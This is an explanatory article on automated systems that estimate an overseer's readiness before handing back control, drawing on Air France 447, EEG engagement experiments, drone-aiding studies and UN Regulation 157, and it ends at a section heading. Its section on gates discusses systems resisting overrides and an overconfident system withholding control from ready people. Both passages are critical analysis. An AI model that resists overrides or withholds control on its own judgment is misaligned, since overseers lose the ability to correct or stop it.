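# AI systems that judge whether their overseer is ready before handing back control

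## Why a system might check on a person before returning control

An overseer is the person responsible for supervising an automated system and for taking over, or making a decision, when needed. Airline pilots do this for autopilots, drivers for partly automated cars, and office workers for AI agents that ask permission before acting. A handback is the return of control, or of a single decision, from the system to the overseer. In the simplest kind, an alarm sounds when the automation reaches its limit, and the overseer has the task whether or not they are ready. Some systems first estimate the overseer's readiness, meaning their present ability to do the required task in the time available, and apply a rule, called a gate, that makes the handback depend on that estimate. The idea began in cockpit research, and it is an open question whether gates make people safer or weaken the human oversight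 they are meant to support.

### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots in control. About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the speed readings stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, the copilot who was flying immediately took manual control and raised the nose to a pitch of 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled, and hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

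The two copilots did not understand what had happened, although by most outward measures they were ready. They were awake, in their seats and talking about the weather ahead, and the more experienced of them had flown 4,479 hours on that type of aircraft. The speed display on the left side was wrong for only 29 seconds. The BEA said that surprise was normal for any crew, since cruise flight is slow and concentration drops, and that these copilots were already busy avoiding turbulence. They noticed that the autopilot had disconnected but not, at first, the loss of speed data that caused it, and no message on their displays identified that problem. Crews also had little practical training in flying by hand at high altitude. At one point the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot ever mentioned it.

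Readiness depends on displays and training as well as on the person in the seat, so the 2009 crash should not be blamed only on the two pilots. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that a Paris appeals court convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter in May 2026 and held them "solely and entirely responsible". Both said they would appeal.

Cars can leave people far less time to take over. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* gives the driving data that the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi released after an accident in March 2025. Its SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h under automated highway assistance when it warned of an obstacle. The driver took over within a second, and about three seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h. According to Xiaomi's first account, reported in Fortune (2025), the car had also issued earlier alerts because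 the driver apparently was not holding the wheel. So the car had some evidence about the driver's readiness well before the handback.

### Why supervising leaves people badly placed to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a quarter of a century before the Air France crash. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants. She started with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the job of monitoring the automated system.

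The first concern is lost skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but someone who has only watched for months may overshoot and correct as a beginner would. They then have trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy input. Takeovers tend to come when something is already wrong, and Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs above-average skill and a lighter load than usual.

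An operator also needs a current picture of what the process is doing. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An overseer who must act within seconds does not have that time and decides on minimal information. Continuous watching does not solve the problem, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve it either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

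Later researchers call the missing picture "situation awareness". The engineer Mica Endsley's influential model divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Christopher Wickens named two ways automation erodes it. Complacent overseers stop looking, which damages perception, and people remember actions less well when they did not generate them, which damages understanding. He gave Air France 447 as an example of the consequences.

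Wickens also warned against assuming that more automation always makes people worse at handling failures. Work that he and colleagues published in 2010 found that it did not necessarily do so, and he suggested that intuitive displays and training for the unexpected might explain why. A readiness check is therefore only one possible remedy. Still, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

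### Who may start the change

If fixed automation leaves people unready, one response is to let the division of work between person and system vary during the work. *Adaptive Automation* (Bernabei and Costantino, 2024), a review of 181 documents, classifies systems by who can change that division. In adaptable automation only the person can reassign tasks, while in adaptive automation the system itself can. Hybrid forms let that authority vary.

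With adaptable automation, the pilot chooses how much automation to use in each phase of flight. An adaptive cockpit would raise the level by itself when it detected that the pilot's workload, the share of mental capacity that current tasks take up, was too high. It might lower the level again in quiet stretches to keep the pilot engaged. Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, that choosing a level of automation is also a task, and an intrusive one for a pilot who is already overloaded.

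In a classic 1988 argument, the engineer William Rouse noted that people need help when demands exceed their capacity, but that asking for help also takes capacity. A person has to notice the trouble, judge that the machine could relieve it, and operate the control that makes it do so. People are therefore least likely to ask for help when they need it most. Rouse concluded that changes will quite likely have to be "initiated by the aid rather than by the human". *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) quotes this passage at length.

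The argument is sound for the case it addresses, which is taking work away from an overloaded person, but a handback gives a person work. The reasoning carries over in part, because a drowsy or confused overseer may be as unable to say "not yet" as an overloaded one is to say "help". It gives a machine grounds to start a change unasked, but not to refuse a change that the person is demanding. Old evidence indicates that people under pressure do demand control. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that operators let the computer carry most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

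Experiments do not settle whether the person or the system should control the level of automation. Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2014), in *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, reviewed trials for designers of future nuclear control rooms. In one, by Sauer, Nickel and Wastell, people who set their own level of automation on a simulated plant tended to choose too little, and did worse than people with any of three fixed levels except when the automation failed. In another, by Kidwell and colleagues, people who controlled the level themselves noticed changes better and felt more confident than people whose level followed their measured performance, but their workload rose. Bernabei and Costantino, by contrast, report experiments in which adaptable systems, where the person sets the level, brought lower workload, fatigue and anxiety than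 adaptive ones, where the system does.

### What sets off a change, and what a machine can know about a person

An adaptive system needs a trigger. Besides the person's own command, Le Blanc and Oxstrand list five:

- Critical events. A particular fault or alarm changes the division of work, whatever state the person is in. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh found that this improved the handling of severe simulated accidents in which people had no time to respond. The rule is simple to build, but it is blind to workload.
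- Performance. The system tracks how well the person does a main or secondary task and steps in when the score falls. This requires a task that the person performs often, which someone who only monitors does not have, and the help comes after the decline.
- Physiology. Heart, brain or eye signals stand in for workload or engagement. They flow continuously and need no action from the person. The equipment can be cumbersome, and the signals differ between people and from day to day in the same person.
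- Models of the operator. Designers predict in advance which situations will overload people and assign a level of automation to each. Nothing needs measuring during operation, so nothing corrects the prediction when a particular person is coping well or badly.
- Hybrids. Two or more of these work together, for instance a physiological measure for ordinary hours and a critical-event rule for emergencies.

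Most studies in the review found some benefit whichever trigger they used, so the triggers are hard to rank. Many also compared adaptive automation only with fully manual work, which almost any automation tends to outperform as long as it does not fail. Two methods did consistently well in the laboratory. One was interfaces through which people delegate whole tasks to the machine. The other was a measure of engagement based on EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, which NASA and the US Air Force tested at length. Le Blanc and Oxstrand nevertheless advised against using EEG in control rooms for the time being because it was too intrusive.

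The autopilot disconnection on Air France 447 was a critical-event trigger that handed control to the crew without checking whether they could take it. To check this, a system needs a readiness estimate, which is its own inference about whether the person is ready. It can base that estimate on three kinds of evidence.

Body signals are the natural choice when there is little other evidence of an operator's state. In the usual method, which Glenn Wilson describes in Hancock and colleagues, researchers record several signals from an operator, or from a group of similar operators, in known mental states and train a classifier on the recordings. The classifier then monitors live signals and notifies the system when the operator seems to need help. It can detect high workload or falling engagement, but it is much less clear how it could detect a false belief. The BEA thought it possible that the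 flying copilot mistook the stall for excessive speed, and an alert pilot's body signals may look much the same whether or not the pilot understands the situation.

Behaviour, such as where a person looks, whether their hands are on the wheel and how fast they answer a prompt, is closer to the task. It is easy to observe and often directly relevant. But a person can behave as expected without paying attention, as Bainbridge's log-keepers did, and an overseer with nothing to do gives the system hardly any behaviour to observe.

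Interaction history is the record of what the person has done with the system, such as takeovers, training sessions, errors caught, or how quickly they have been approving an AI agent's requests. It can reveal skill and gradual changes that a single measurement misses, but it doesn't show the person's current condition and covers only situations similar to those on record. For example, the Air France crew had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but with different symptoms and without the large number of messages they faced over the Atlantic.

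### What a gate may do

A gate that only advises tells the overseer, or a colleague, that the overseer seems unready, and leaves the decision to them. This is the mildest power a gate can have. But in another experiment that Le Blanc and Oxstrand describe, Kaber and Riley compared a computer that suggested changes in automation with one that imposed them. People did better when the changes were mandatory, apparently because weighing each suggestion added to their work.

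A gate can also delay the handover, so that the machine keeps control a little longer while it wakes the person or gives them time to understand the situation. Delay suits slow processes but is little help to a driver three seconds from a barrier. A gate can also withhold control entirely, in which case the machine shuts the process down, stops the vehicle or sends the decision to somebody else. Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the obvious answer for plants where a shutdown is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight doesn't have that option.

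Resisting an override is different in kind from checking on a person before returning control. An override lets the overseer take control or stop the system without its agreement. As long as overrides work, a ready person whom the system wrongly judges unready can correct the error by reaching for the controls. If the system resists, nobody in the cockpit or the car can correct it. The error may also coincide with a fault in the system's driving or flying, which is when the overseer would want to step in. The attempt to take over is also evidence that intervention may be needed, since people rarely grab a wheel for no reason. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that designers treat human variability as a liability when it is an indispensable asset, without which few of their own remedies would work. A system that resists overrides loses that asset in unforeseen cases,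 where it is most useful.

Air France 447 supports the opposing case, because the crew's own inputs stalled the aircraft, an A330. In its normal control mode, the A330 has protections that stop any pilot, ready or not, from flying at too steep an angle to the airflow. The loss of speed data switched the aircraft to a mode without them. Yet the same protections may have done harm that night, because the BEA considered it possible that the flying copilot shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, and so did not believe the stall warning.

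### When handing back is the better bet

A short calculation gives the conditions under which a gate should let a handback through. Let p be the probability that the overseer is ready. Let r be the expected cost of handing control to a ready person, u the cost of handing it to an unready one, and k the cost of the machine keeping control, with k somewhere between r and u. Handing back has an expected cost of pr + (1 − p)u. Keeping control costs k. Handing back is therefore better when pr + (1 − p)u is less than k, which rearranges to:

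p > (u − k) / (u − r)

Suppose the expected harm is r = 1 if the system hands control to a ready person and u = 100 if it hands control to an unready one. If the system is still fairly competent and the expected harm of keeping control is k = 10, it should hand back only when the probability that the person is ready is above 90/99, or about 0.91. If the system is struggling and k = 50, the threshold falls to 50/99, or about 0.51.

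The formula compares two errors. If the system judges an unready person ready and hands back control, the loss is u − k greater than if it had kept control. If it judges a ready person unready and keeps control, the loss is k − r greater than if it had handed control back. When k = 10, these differences are 90 and 9, so the first error is ten times as bad. When k = 50, they are 50 and 49, so the two errors are almost equally bad.

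Delaying the handback can have a lower expected cost than either handing back control immediately or never handing it back. Suppose k = 10 and p = 0.8, so an immediate handback has an expected cost of 20.8. If an alert and thirty more seconds of automated control would add a cost of 2 and raise p to 0.95, then waiting and then handing back control has a total expected cost of 7.95.

At the extremes, the person's state doesn't affect the decision. When the machine can do no better than an unready human, k equals u, the threshold is zero, and the machine should hand back control whether or not the person is ready. Air France 447 was close to this, since the autopilot had lost the data it relied on. Making the handover wait for a readiness check would not have helped. Help could only have come from earlier training or from a clearer message about the speed data at the time. At the other extreme,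 a machine whose estimate of k is below r has a threshold above 1, so no evidence of readiness, however strong, would lead it to return control.

The system estimates both p and k, and k is an estimate of its own competence. Suppose the true value of k is 50 but an overconfident system puts it at 10. It will then wrongly withhold control from everyone whose chance of being ready is between 0.51 and 0.91. For a person at 0.7, handing back control has an expected loss of 30.7, while keeping it has a true expected loss of 50. A better estimate of readiness would not fix this, because the error is in the system's estimate of its own competence. Faults can cause such an error without any obvious sign. Bainbridge observed that an automatic controller can hide a developing failure by compensating for it, so that the trend does not show until it is beyond control.

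## Brain-signal experiments at NASA and the US Air Force

A system that decides when to hand back control needs some measure of the state of the person who will receive it. In the 1990s, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia tried to get one from EEG. *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995) described a system that switched a task between a person and a computer based on how engaged the person seemed from their brain activity. The researchers called this a biocybernetic loop because brain activity changed the task, which in turn changed brain activity. They first used it to check whether designs for automated flight decks suited human capabilities. Later experimenters treated it as adaptive automation in its own right and tested whether it helped people do their work, with conflicting results.

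### How the loop works

Software splits the EEG signal from electrodes on the scalp into frequencies and measures the power in three bands. Prinzel and colleagues explain what usually goes with each. Someone who is alert and working hard tends to show beta waves, which are small and fast (13 to 22 cycles per second in their analysis). Someone awake but less alert shows more alpha waves (8 to 13), and someone drowsy shows more theta waves (4 to 8). The engagement index puts all three into one number:

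engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Later studies multiply the result by 20 to make it easier to read. If beta makes up 20% of the total power, alpha 25% and theta 15%, the index is 20 × 20/40, or 10. If the person's attention starts to drift, so that beta falls to 15% and alpha rises to 30%, the index drops to 20 × 15/45, or about 6.7.

In most of the experiments the index controlled a tracking task, one of a set of simple computer tasks that resemble cockpit work. A circle drifts about on a screen and the person uses a joystick to hold it on a cross in the centre. In automatic mode the computer does the tracking and the person only watches. In the version that Prinzel and colleagues used, the loop ran like this:

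1. The person sits quietly, first with eyes open and then with eyes closed, while the system records an average index. This becomes the person's baseline.
2. Once the task begins, the system computes the index from the latest 20 seconds of EEG.
3. Every two seconds it moves the 20-second window forward by two seconds and computes the index again.
4. If the index is below the baseline, the person gets the tracking task. If it is above the baseline, the computer takes the task over.

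Earlier versions had no such baseline. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the original experiment with a 40-second window and a rule based only on whether the index was rising or falling. When a person who was nearly asleep became slightly more alert, the index rose and the system took the task away from them. Later versions fixed this problem by comparing the index with the person's own baseline.

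The sliding window steadies the index but makes it slow to change, since each new value shares 18 of its 20 seconds with the previous one. Ten seconds after someone's attention lapses, half of the window still comes from before the lapse. On Air France 447, the copilot who was flying had raised the nose within that time. An index like this can follow a gradual loss of engagement over minutes, but a system cannot use it to judge whether a person is ready at the moment an autopilot disconnects.

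### Choosing a formula by how the loop behaves

No independent measure of engagement existed to check the formula against, so Pope and colleagues borrowed a test from control engineering. They ran people through the loop with four candidate formulas and three control formulas, and tried two opposite switching rules.

Under negative feedback, the person gets the tracking task when the index falls, and the computer takes over when it rises. If the index reflects engagement, and steering is more engaging than watching, the index should rise after the person starts steering and fall after the computer takes over. The system should therefore settle into short, regular cycles.

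Positive feedback reverses the rule, so each switch pushes the index further in the direction it was already moving. An engaged person keeps doing the task and stays engaged, while a disengaged person keeps watching, so the stretches in each mode should become long and irregular. A formula unrelated to engagement would behave much the same under both rules. A large contrast between them therefore suggests that the formula tracks engagement, and beta/(alpha + theta) did best on this test.

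Freeman pointed out that this first experiment had only six participants. His replication had 36, with 12 for each of three formulas. Beta/(alpha + theta) again produced more switches under negative feedback than under positive, in all three 16-minute trials. Neither beta/alpha nor a formula that used alpha alone gave a consistent pattern. Tracking was slightly better under negative feedback, with an average error of 11.07 against 12.03, but technical problems left performance data for only 18 participants.

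Passing this test shows only that the index responds when a person has the tracking task. That task also involves moving a hand and following a target closely, so any signal that changes with either would pass too. Freeman later cited this uncertainty about hand movement as one reason for trying the loop on a task where people hardly move.

### Giving control to people who are not engaged

Under negative feedback, the loop returns manual control to a person when their engagement drops, in order to re-engage them. A readiness gate instead withholds the task while the person seems disengaged and returns it once they seem ready.

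A readiness gate follows the positive-feedback rule, which the NASA researchers included as the condition they expected to go badly. Prinzel and colleagues explain that when engagement is low, positive feedback automates the task, and having nothing to do should lower engagement further. In their experiment, people whose own EEG controlled the task tracked better under negative feedback than under positive, and counted an average of about 94 of the 96 target tones, compared with 83. Waiting for someone to become ready may not work if the waiting itself makes them less ready, so a gate needs some way to raise the person's engagement, such as an alert or a small task.

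When the task is a circle on a screen, wrongly judging a person ready does almost no harm, so the system can hand back control to rouse them. That does not justify giving a drowsy driver the wheel at motorway speed, where the same approach could kill someone. A cockpit could combine rousing the crew with checking their readiness by returning small tasks to them during quiet stretches of cruise, when mistakes do little harm, and running a separate check before an urgent handback. None of the NASA experiments tested that combination.

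### Yoked controls

Comparing negative with positive feedback cannot show that reading brain signals was useful, because negative feedback also produces more switches between modes, and frequent switching can help by itself. Prinzel and colleagues describe a study by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which six pilots alternated between manual and automatic tracking on a fixed timetable that did not depend on EEG. The pilots tracked better when the mode changed every 15 seconds than when it changed every 30 or 60. A follow-up with nine people found the same thing, though the participants also rated the fast schedule as harder work.

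Prinzel and colleagues divided 36 people into three groups of 12. In the adaptive group, each person's own EEG controlled the switching. Each person in the yoked group got the exact schedule that one person in the adaptive group had produced, regardless of their own EEG. The random group got about as many switches as the adaptive group, but at random times. Everyone did one 16-minute trial under each feedback rule, or under a schedule taken from it, while counting occasional high tones in a stream of low ones.

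The adaptive group had an average tracking error of 8.55, compared with 11.06 for the yoked group and 10.45 for the random group. Its average workload rating was 63.7, compared with 88.0 for the yoked group and 88.5 for the random group. The advantage came from negative feedback. Under that rule, the adaptive group tracked better than any other combination of group and rule.

The yoked control group had the same number of switches at the same moments, the same amount of manual practice and the same rests as the other group. If these had produced the benefit, the yoked group would have done equally well. The groups differed only in whether the switches matched the person's own state.

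The advantage may have come from badly timed switches hurting the yoked and random groups, rather than from well-timed switches helping. Participants in those groups could lose the task just as they settled into it and get it back for no reason they could see. The experiment had no group with regular, predictable switches, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. The overall difference in tracking among the three groups also only just passed the usual 5% threshold, although the evidence that the advantage depended on negative feedback was stronger.

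A second yoked experiment from the same research programme suggested the opposite. In *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters*, Freeman (2000) had 70 people watch pairs of lines flash on a screen for 40 minutes and respond when the lines were slightly taller than usual. Under negative feedback, a low index raised the rate from 20 flashes a minute to 60, and a high index cut it to six. This group caught a larger share of targets in the last ten minutes than in the first, but their yoked partners also improved after an initial dip. The positive-feedback group and its yoked partners both fell below 50% of targets caught. Performance seemed to depend on the schedule of flash rates, regardless of whose brain signals had produced it. Freeman suggested that the changing flash rate might itself have kept people alert, and said that the result needed replication.

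Two other groups in that experiment saw flashes at a constant rate, one fast and one slow. The fast group had a higher engagement index for most of the session and responded more quickly than the slow group, but caught a smaller share of the targets. A high index can therefore accompany poor detection, which is a problem for using it to measure readiness. The result doesn't show that engagement harms performance, because the fast task was harder.

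### When people have several things to do

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues gave 40 students three tasks at once, since real overseers rarely have only one. The students tracked a circle, kept fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off, and watched four gauges that an automated system was supposed to correct, stepping in when it failed. They also had to remember readings from other displays around the screen, which measured their situation awareness. The EEG-based system switched only the tracking task between manual and automatic control. Half of the students triggered the switches with their own EEG, and each of the others got the same switches as a student in that half.

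After excluding four students who could not do the tasks adequately, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in tracking, fuel management, monitoring or workload. A second experiment replaced the EEG with the space bar, which automated the tracking for ten seconds when pressed. It involved 40 more students, 36 of whom stayed in the analysis. Yoked partners again got the same schedule but could not control it.

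| Average result | EEG switches | Yoked to EEG group | Person switches | Yoked to person-switching group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel management error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Automation failures caught | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Display readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload rating | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

In the second experiment, the students who controlled the automation managed the fuel significantly worse than their yoked partners and reported a significantly higher workload. The other differences between paired groups in the table were not significant. Bailey and colleagues concluded that deciding when to ask for help is an extra task that takes attention away from the other tasks. Rouse made the same argument in 1988 for letting the machine start the change, and this experiment provides some data to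 support it.

The data are less clear than the conclusion suggests. The students could automate the tracking for only ten seconds at a time, and then had to resume it. The researchers acknowledged that a longer period, or letting students choose when to end it, might have been less of a burden. Most students used the automation only about 7% of the time. Those who used it more tracked worse. The researchers blamed the distraction of using it, but students who were already struggling would also have turned it on more often.

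Bailey and colleagues compared the two experiments and found that students whose EEG triggered the switching reported about 20% less workload than students who did the switching themselves. No performance measure differed significantly. The students had not been randomly assigned between the experiments, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

One result was encouraging for the EEG loop. Among students on a yoked schedule, those who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation recalled fewer display readings than less complacent students did. Under the EEG loop, there was no such gap. But this was one significant result among many tests, so it needs to be replicated before anybody designs a system around it.

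Earlier experiments had much better results, but Bailey and colleagues point out that several of them compared negative feedback with positive feedback, which drives engagement to extremes. Part of the apparent gain may therefore have been harm from the positive feedback. This doesn't explain the results from Prinzel and colleagues' yoked groups. Their participants had only the circle and the tones to attend to, and the index may be more informative when there is little else to be engaged in. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, a high reading could have come from a student absorbed in the fuel pumps while the circle drifted away.

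Chance is another possible explanation. By a standard calculation, a comparison between groups of 18 has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, nearly a whole standard deviation, so Bailey and colleagues could easily have missed a modest benefit. Experiments with groups of 12, like the one in 2001, tend to produce a significant result only when chance has exaggerated the effect.

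### The Air Force's objections

Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, doubted that designers could learn much about real work from the NASA experiments, because control of the task switched every 14 to 19 seconds. Those intervals come from Prinzel and colleagues, whose participants averaged 69 switches in 16 minutes under negative feedback and 51 under positive. It is hard to think of a cockpit task that a pilot could usefully take up and drop that often. The pace is also a problem for the index, because if a mode lasts 14 seconds on average and the window covers 20, most readings mix brain activity from both modes.

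Wilson and Russell also objected that the tracking error reset at each switch. Someone who gets many short turns therefore starts from a good position more often, and their average error falls even if they steer no better. This is a serious problem for any comparison of negative with positive feedback, because negative feedback produces more switches. It matters less for the yoked comparison, since yoked participants had the same resets at the same times.

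Their remaining criticism was that nobody had validated the index on the task it controlled. Prinzel and colleagues reported that the index averaged about 8 in manual mode and 12 in automatic mode under negative feedback, and that positive feedback reversed the pattern, but the switching rule guarantees these results. If a system assigns automatic mode whenever the index is high, the index will be high in automatic mode even if it measures nothing of interest.

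### Ten operators and four drones

In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding* (2007), Wilson and Russell had ten operators each supervise four simulated drones on an attack mission. They trained a separate neural network for each operator, rather than applying one formula to everyone. Each network learned to tell high workload from low using that person's physiological signals. When it detected high workload, the system eased the task.

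The Air Force aid lightened the work to guard against overload, whereas NASA's loop mainly guarded against boredom by giving work back to people whose attention was drifting. The Air Force aid never had to judge whether someone was fit to take control.

The researchers used two settings for the difficult version of the mission, one fitted to each operator's own limits and the other a single level taken from the group's average. The networks classified workload correctly 83.6% of the time at the individual settings and 75.5% at the group setting. A likely reason is that a level that overloads one person may leave another comfortable, so the label "high workload" was wrong for some operators at the group setting.

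When aiding was set individually for each operator, successful weapon releases rose from 30% to 80%. Aiding at random times raised the rate far less, so the benefit depended on giving help when the operator was overloaded.

The random condition partly serves as a yoked control, but it does not show whether the system needed physiological signals to find the right moment. The simulation software determined how hard the mission was at any time, so a simple rule that gave help whenever the difficulty reached the operator's personal limit might have worked about as well. To show that physiological signals add something, an experiment would have to compare them with such a rule.

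The sample also had only ten operators, so one person going from complete failure to complete success would raise the average by ten percentage points. A 50-point gain is still large enough to take seriously, but its exact size means little.

If an operator is overloaded half of the time and the network makes both kinds of mistake equally often, it is right 83.6% of the time when it classifies the operator as not overloaded. That is accurate enough for deciding whether to offer help, because unneeded help does little damage. It would not be accurate enough for a handback from a fairly competent system, where the probability of readiness may have to exceed 91%. Readiness also requires the operator to know what the drones are doing, which the absence of overload doesn't show.

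### DARPA's programme and a rival without sensors

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a much larger effort of this kind called Augmented Cognition. Morrison, Kobus and Brown (2006) describe its second phase in *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress*. Four industry teams built systems that read a person's state from sensors and changed how information reached them. Honeywell reported an improvement of 380% for soldiers on foot, DaimlerChrysler up to 108% for drivers of armoured vehicles, Lockheed Martin 642% for sailors who assign missiles to targets, and Boeing 241% for drone operators.

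These numbers aren't comparable with each other or with NASA's results, which look modest beside them, because each team worked on a different mental bottleneck, such as attention or working memory, and defined it in terms of its own task. To its credit, DARPA set the targets beforehand. Still, a 642% improvement in how much a person handles on one specially chosen task is weak evidence of how much better that person would do the whole job. DaimlerChrysler's figure, the smallest of the four, came from tests in real driving conditions.

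A simpler trigger also worked. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had people run a simulated reconnaissance mission with an aircraft and a ground vehicle while answering radio messages. They also had to notice when an icon occasionally moved on their map. The software tracked how many of these changes each person caught, and switched on automatic target recognition if accuracy fell below a threshold.

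This arrangement used no electrodes and no neural network that needed training. People noticed more changes and reported less workload with it than with automated target recognition that did not depend on their performance. Both kinds of automation did better than fully manual work, and situation awareness was also better with automation.

Noticing the moving icons is a small, frequent test of awareness, so a performance trigger has something to score even when a person is mostly monitoring. This test measures what an overseer needs at a handback more directly than EEG does, because noticing that a unit has moved is part of knowing the situation. But Parasuraman and colleagues compared only manual, static and adaptive conditions. Without a yoked group, they could not tell how much of the benefit came from good timing and how much came from getting the aid in shorter or different stretches.

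### Whether the gains hold up

A physiological trigger can help only if the system can detect the person's state. *A Systematic Literature Review of Operator State Detection using Physiological Measures* (Duffy and Feltman, 2022) covers 32 studies from 2010 to 2021, selected from more than 8,500 search results, that might help the US Army monitor its helicopter pilots. EEG and eye measures looked the most promising, and the evidence was strongest for detecting workload, fatigue and inattention. Only one eligible study dealt with hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen.

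Most of the evidence came from simulators that don't move. Many samples were small, and it is unknown how well some of the sensors would work in the vibration and extreme temperatures of a helicopter. Of the 16 studies of workload, only two built and tested a classifier, the kind a working system needs. The rest mostly checked whether a signal differed on average between easy and hard conditions. That standard is much easier to meet, because a signal can differ reliably on average across twenty people and still give the wrong result for one pilot at a given time. In one of the two classifier studies, accuracy ranged from 46% to 100%.

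Duffy and Feltman also excluded a closed-loop study in which EEG detected fatigue and triggered an audible alert, because the study focused on how well the alert worked. Their review therefore covers how well machines can detect states such as fatigue, but leaves open whether acting on the detection helps.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, addresses that second question with a meta-analysis of 35 experiments published since 2000. It measures benefits in standard deviations to put different tasks on one scale. Compared with manual work or fixed automation, adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and reduced workload by about 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75). For safety measures, such as noticing critical events and recovering from failures, the benefit was about 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55). If scores follow a bell curve, a benefit of 0.35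 means the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 64% of people without it. This is useful but modest, and much smaller than the jump from 30% to 80% in the drone experiment.

In Johnson's ranking, triggers that respond to the person's state, the kind the NASA and Air Force researchers used, did best. Critical events came next, and performance triggers gave the smallest and least consistent gains. One explanation is that people may experience a performance trigger as a punishment, because the system takes over just after they make a mistake, and some worry about it happening again.

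The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Johnson gives no separate effect size for each trigger, so readers cannot see how much the triggers differ or how many experiments tested each one. The trigger that worked in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment was of the lowest-ranked kind. Johnson also counts systems as adaptive when the person starts the change, although Bailey and colleagues found that starting it oneself can have a drawback. Because Johnson compares adaptive systems with manual control or fixed automation, the averages include any benefit from switching alone, which yoked controls are designed to remove.

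If the true benefit is around a third of a standard deviation, the conflict among the earlier experiments is not surprising. An experiment that compares two separate groups needs about 130 people in each to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size. Prinzel and colleagues had 12, and Bailey and colleagues had 18. At those sizes, some experiments will show a large gain and others will show none, even if the loop helps equally in all of them.

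A handback also depends on how well people can still do the task without help, and Johnson found very little evidence on this. None of the experiments measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. In two of them, people did the task by hand after working with adaptive automation. They did as well as people who had used fixed automation in one experiment and slightly worse in the other.

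## What the rules for automated cars require before a driver takes over

Under conditional automation (Level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5), a car does all the driving on certain roads. The driver may stop watching but must take over when the car signals. The law requires these cars to check that the driver is ready. The main rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and a United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

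The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and a revision in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. While active, the system must handle every situation, including its own failures, and be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. A car that can do this has time to check whether its driver is ready. The driver of the Xiaomi SU7 that crashed in 2025 had about three seconds between taking over and hitting the barrier.

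### Checking that the driver is available

The car has to monitor whether the driver is in the seat, wearing the seat belt and available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must ask them to take over. The regulation calls this request a transition demand.

Because availability is harder to observe, the regulation requires the car to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have each shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds. Its examples are use of a control that only the driver can reach, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movements of the head or body. Manufacturers choose the signs and must justify the choice with evidence. They can make the test stricter, since "at any time, the system may deem the driver unavailable", but they cannot accept a single sign or rely on signs more than 30 seconds old.

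The car must immediately give a distinctive warning if the driver fails this test or if the car can monitor fewer than two signs, for instance because something is covering the camera. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car must ask the driver to take over.

In the slowest case the law allows, a driver faints just after showing two signs of availability. The warning begins 30 seconds later, and the request to take over comes 15 seconds after that. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 1.6 kilometres in those 45 seconds. The system is still driving during this time, so the delay is dangerous only if something else goes wrong.

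The same test applies when the driver switches the system on, so the car will not start driving for someone who already seems unavailable. If the driver becomes unavailable later, the car still asks them to take over, partly to rouse them. The switches to manual control in NASA's negative-feedback loop had a similar purpose, but here the car keeps driving until the driver acts.

### The request, the escalation and the stop

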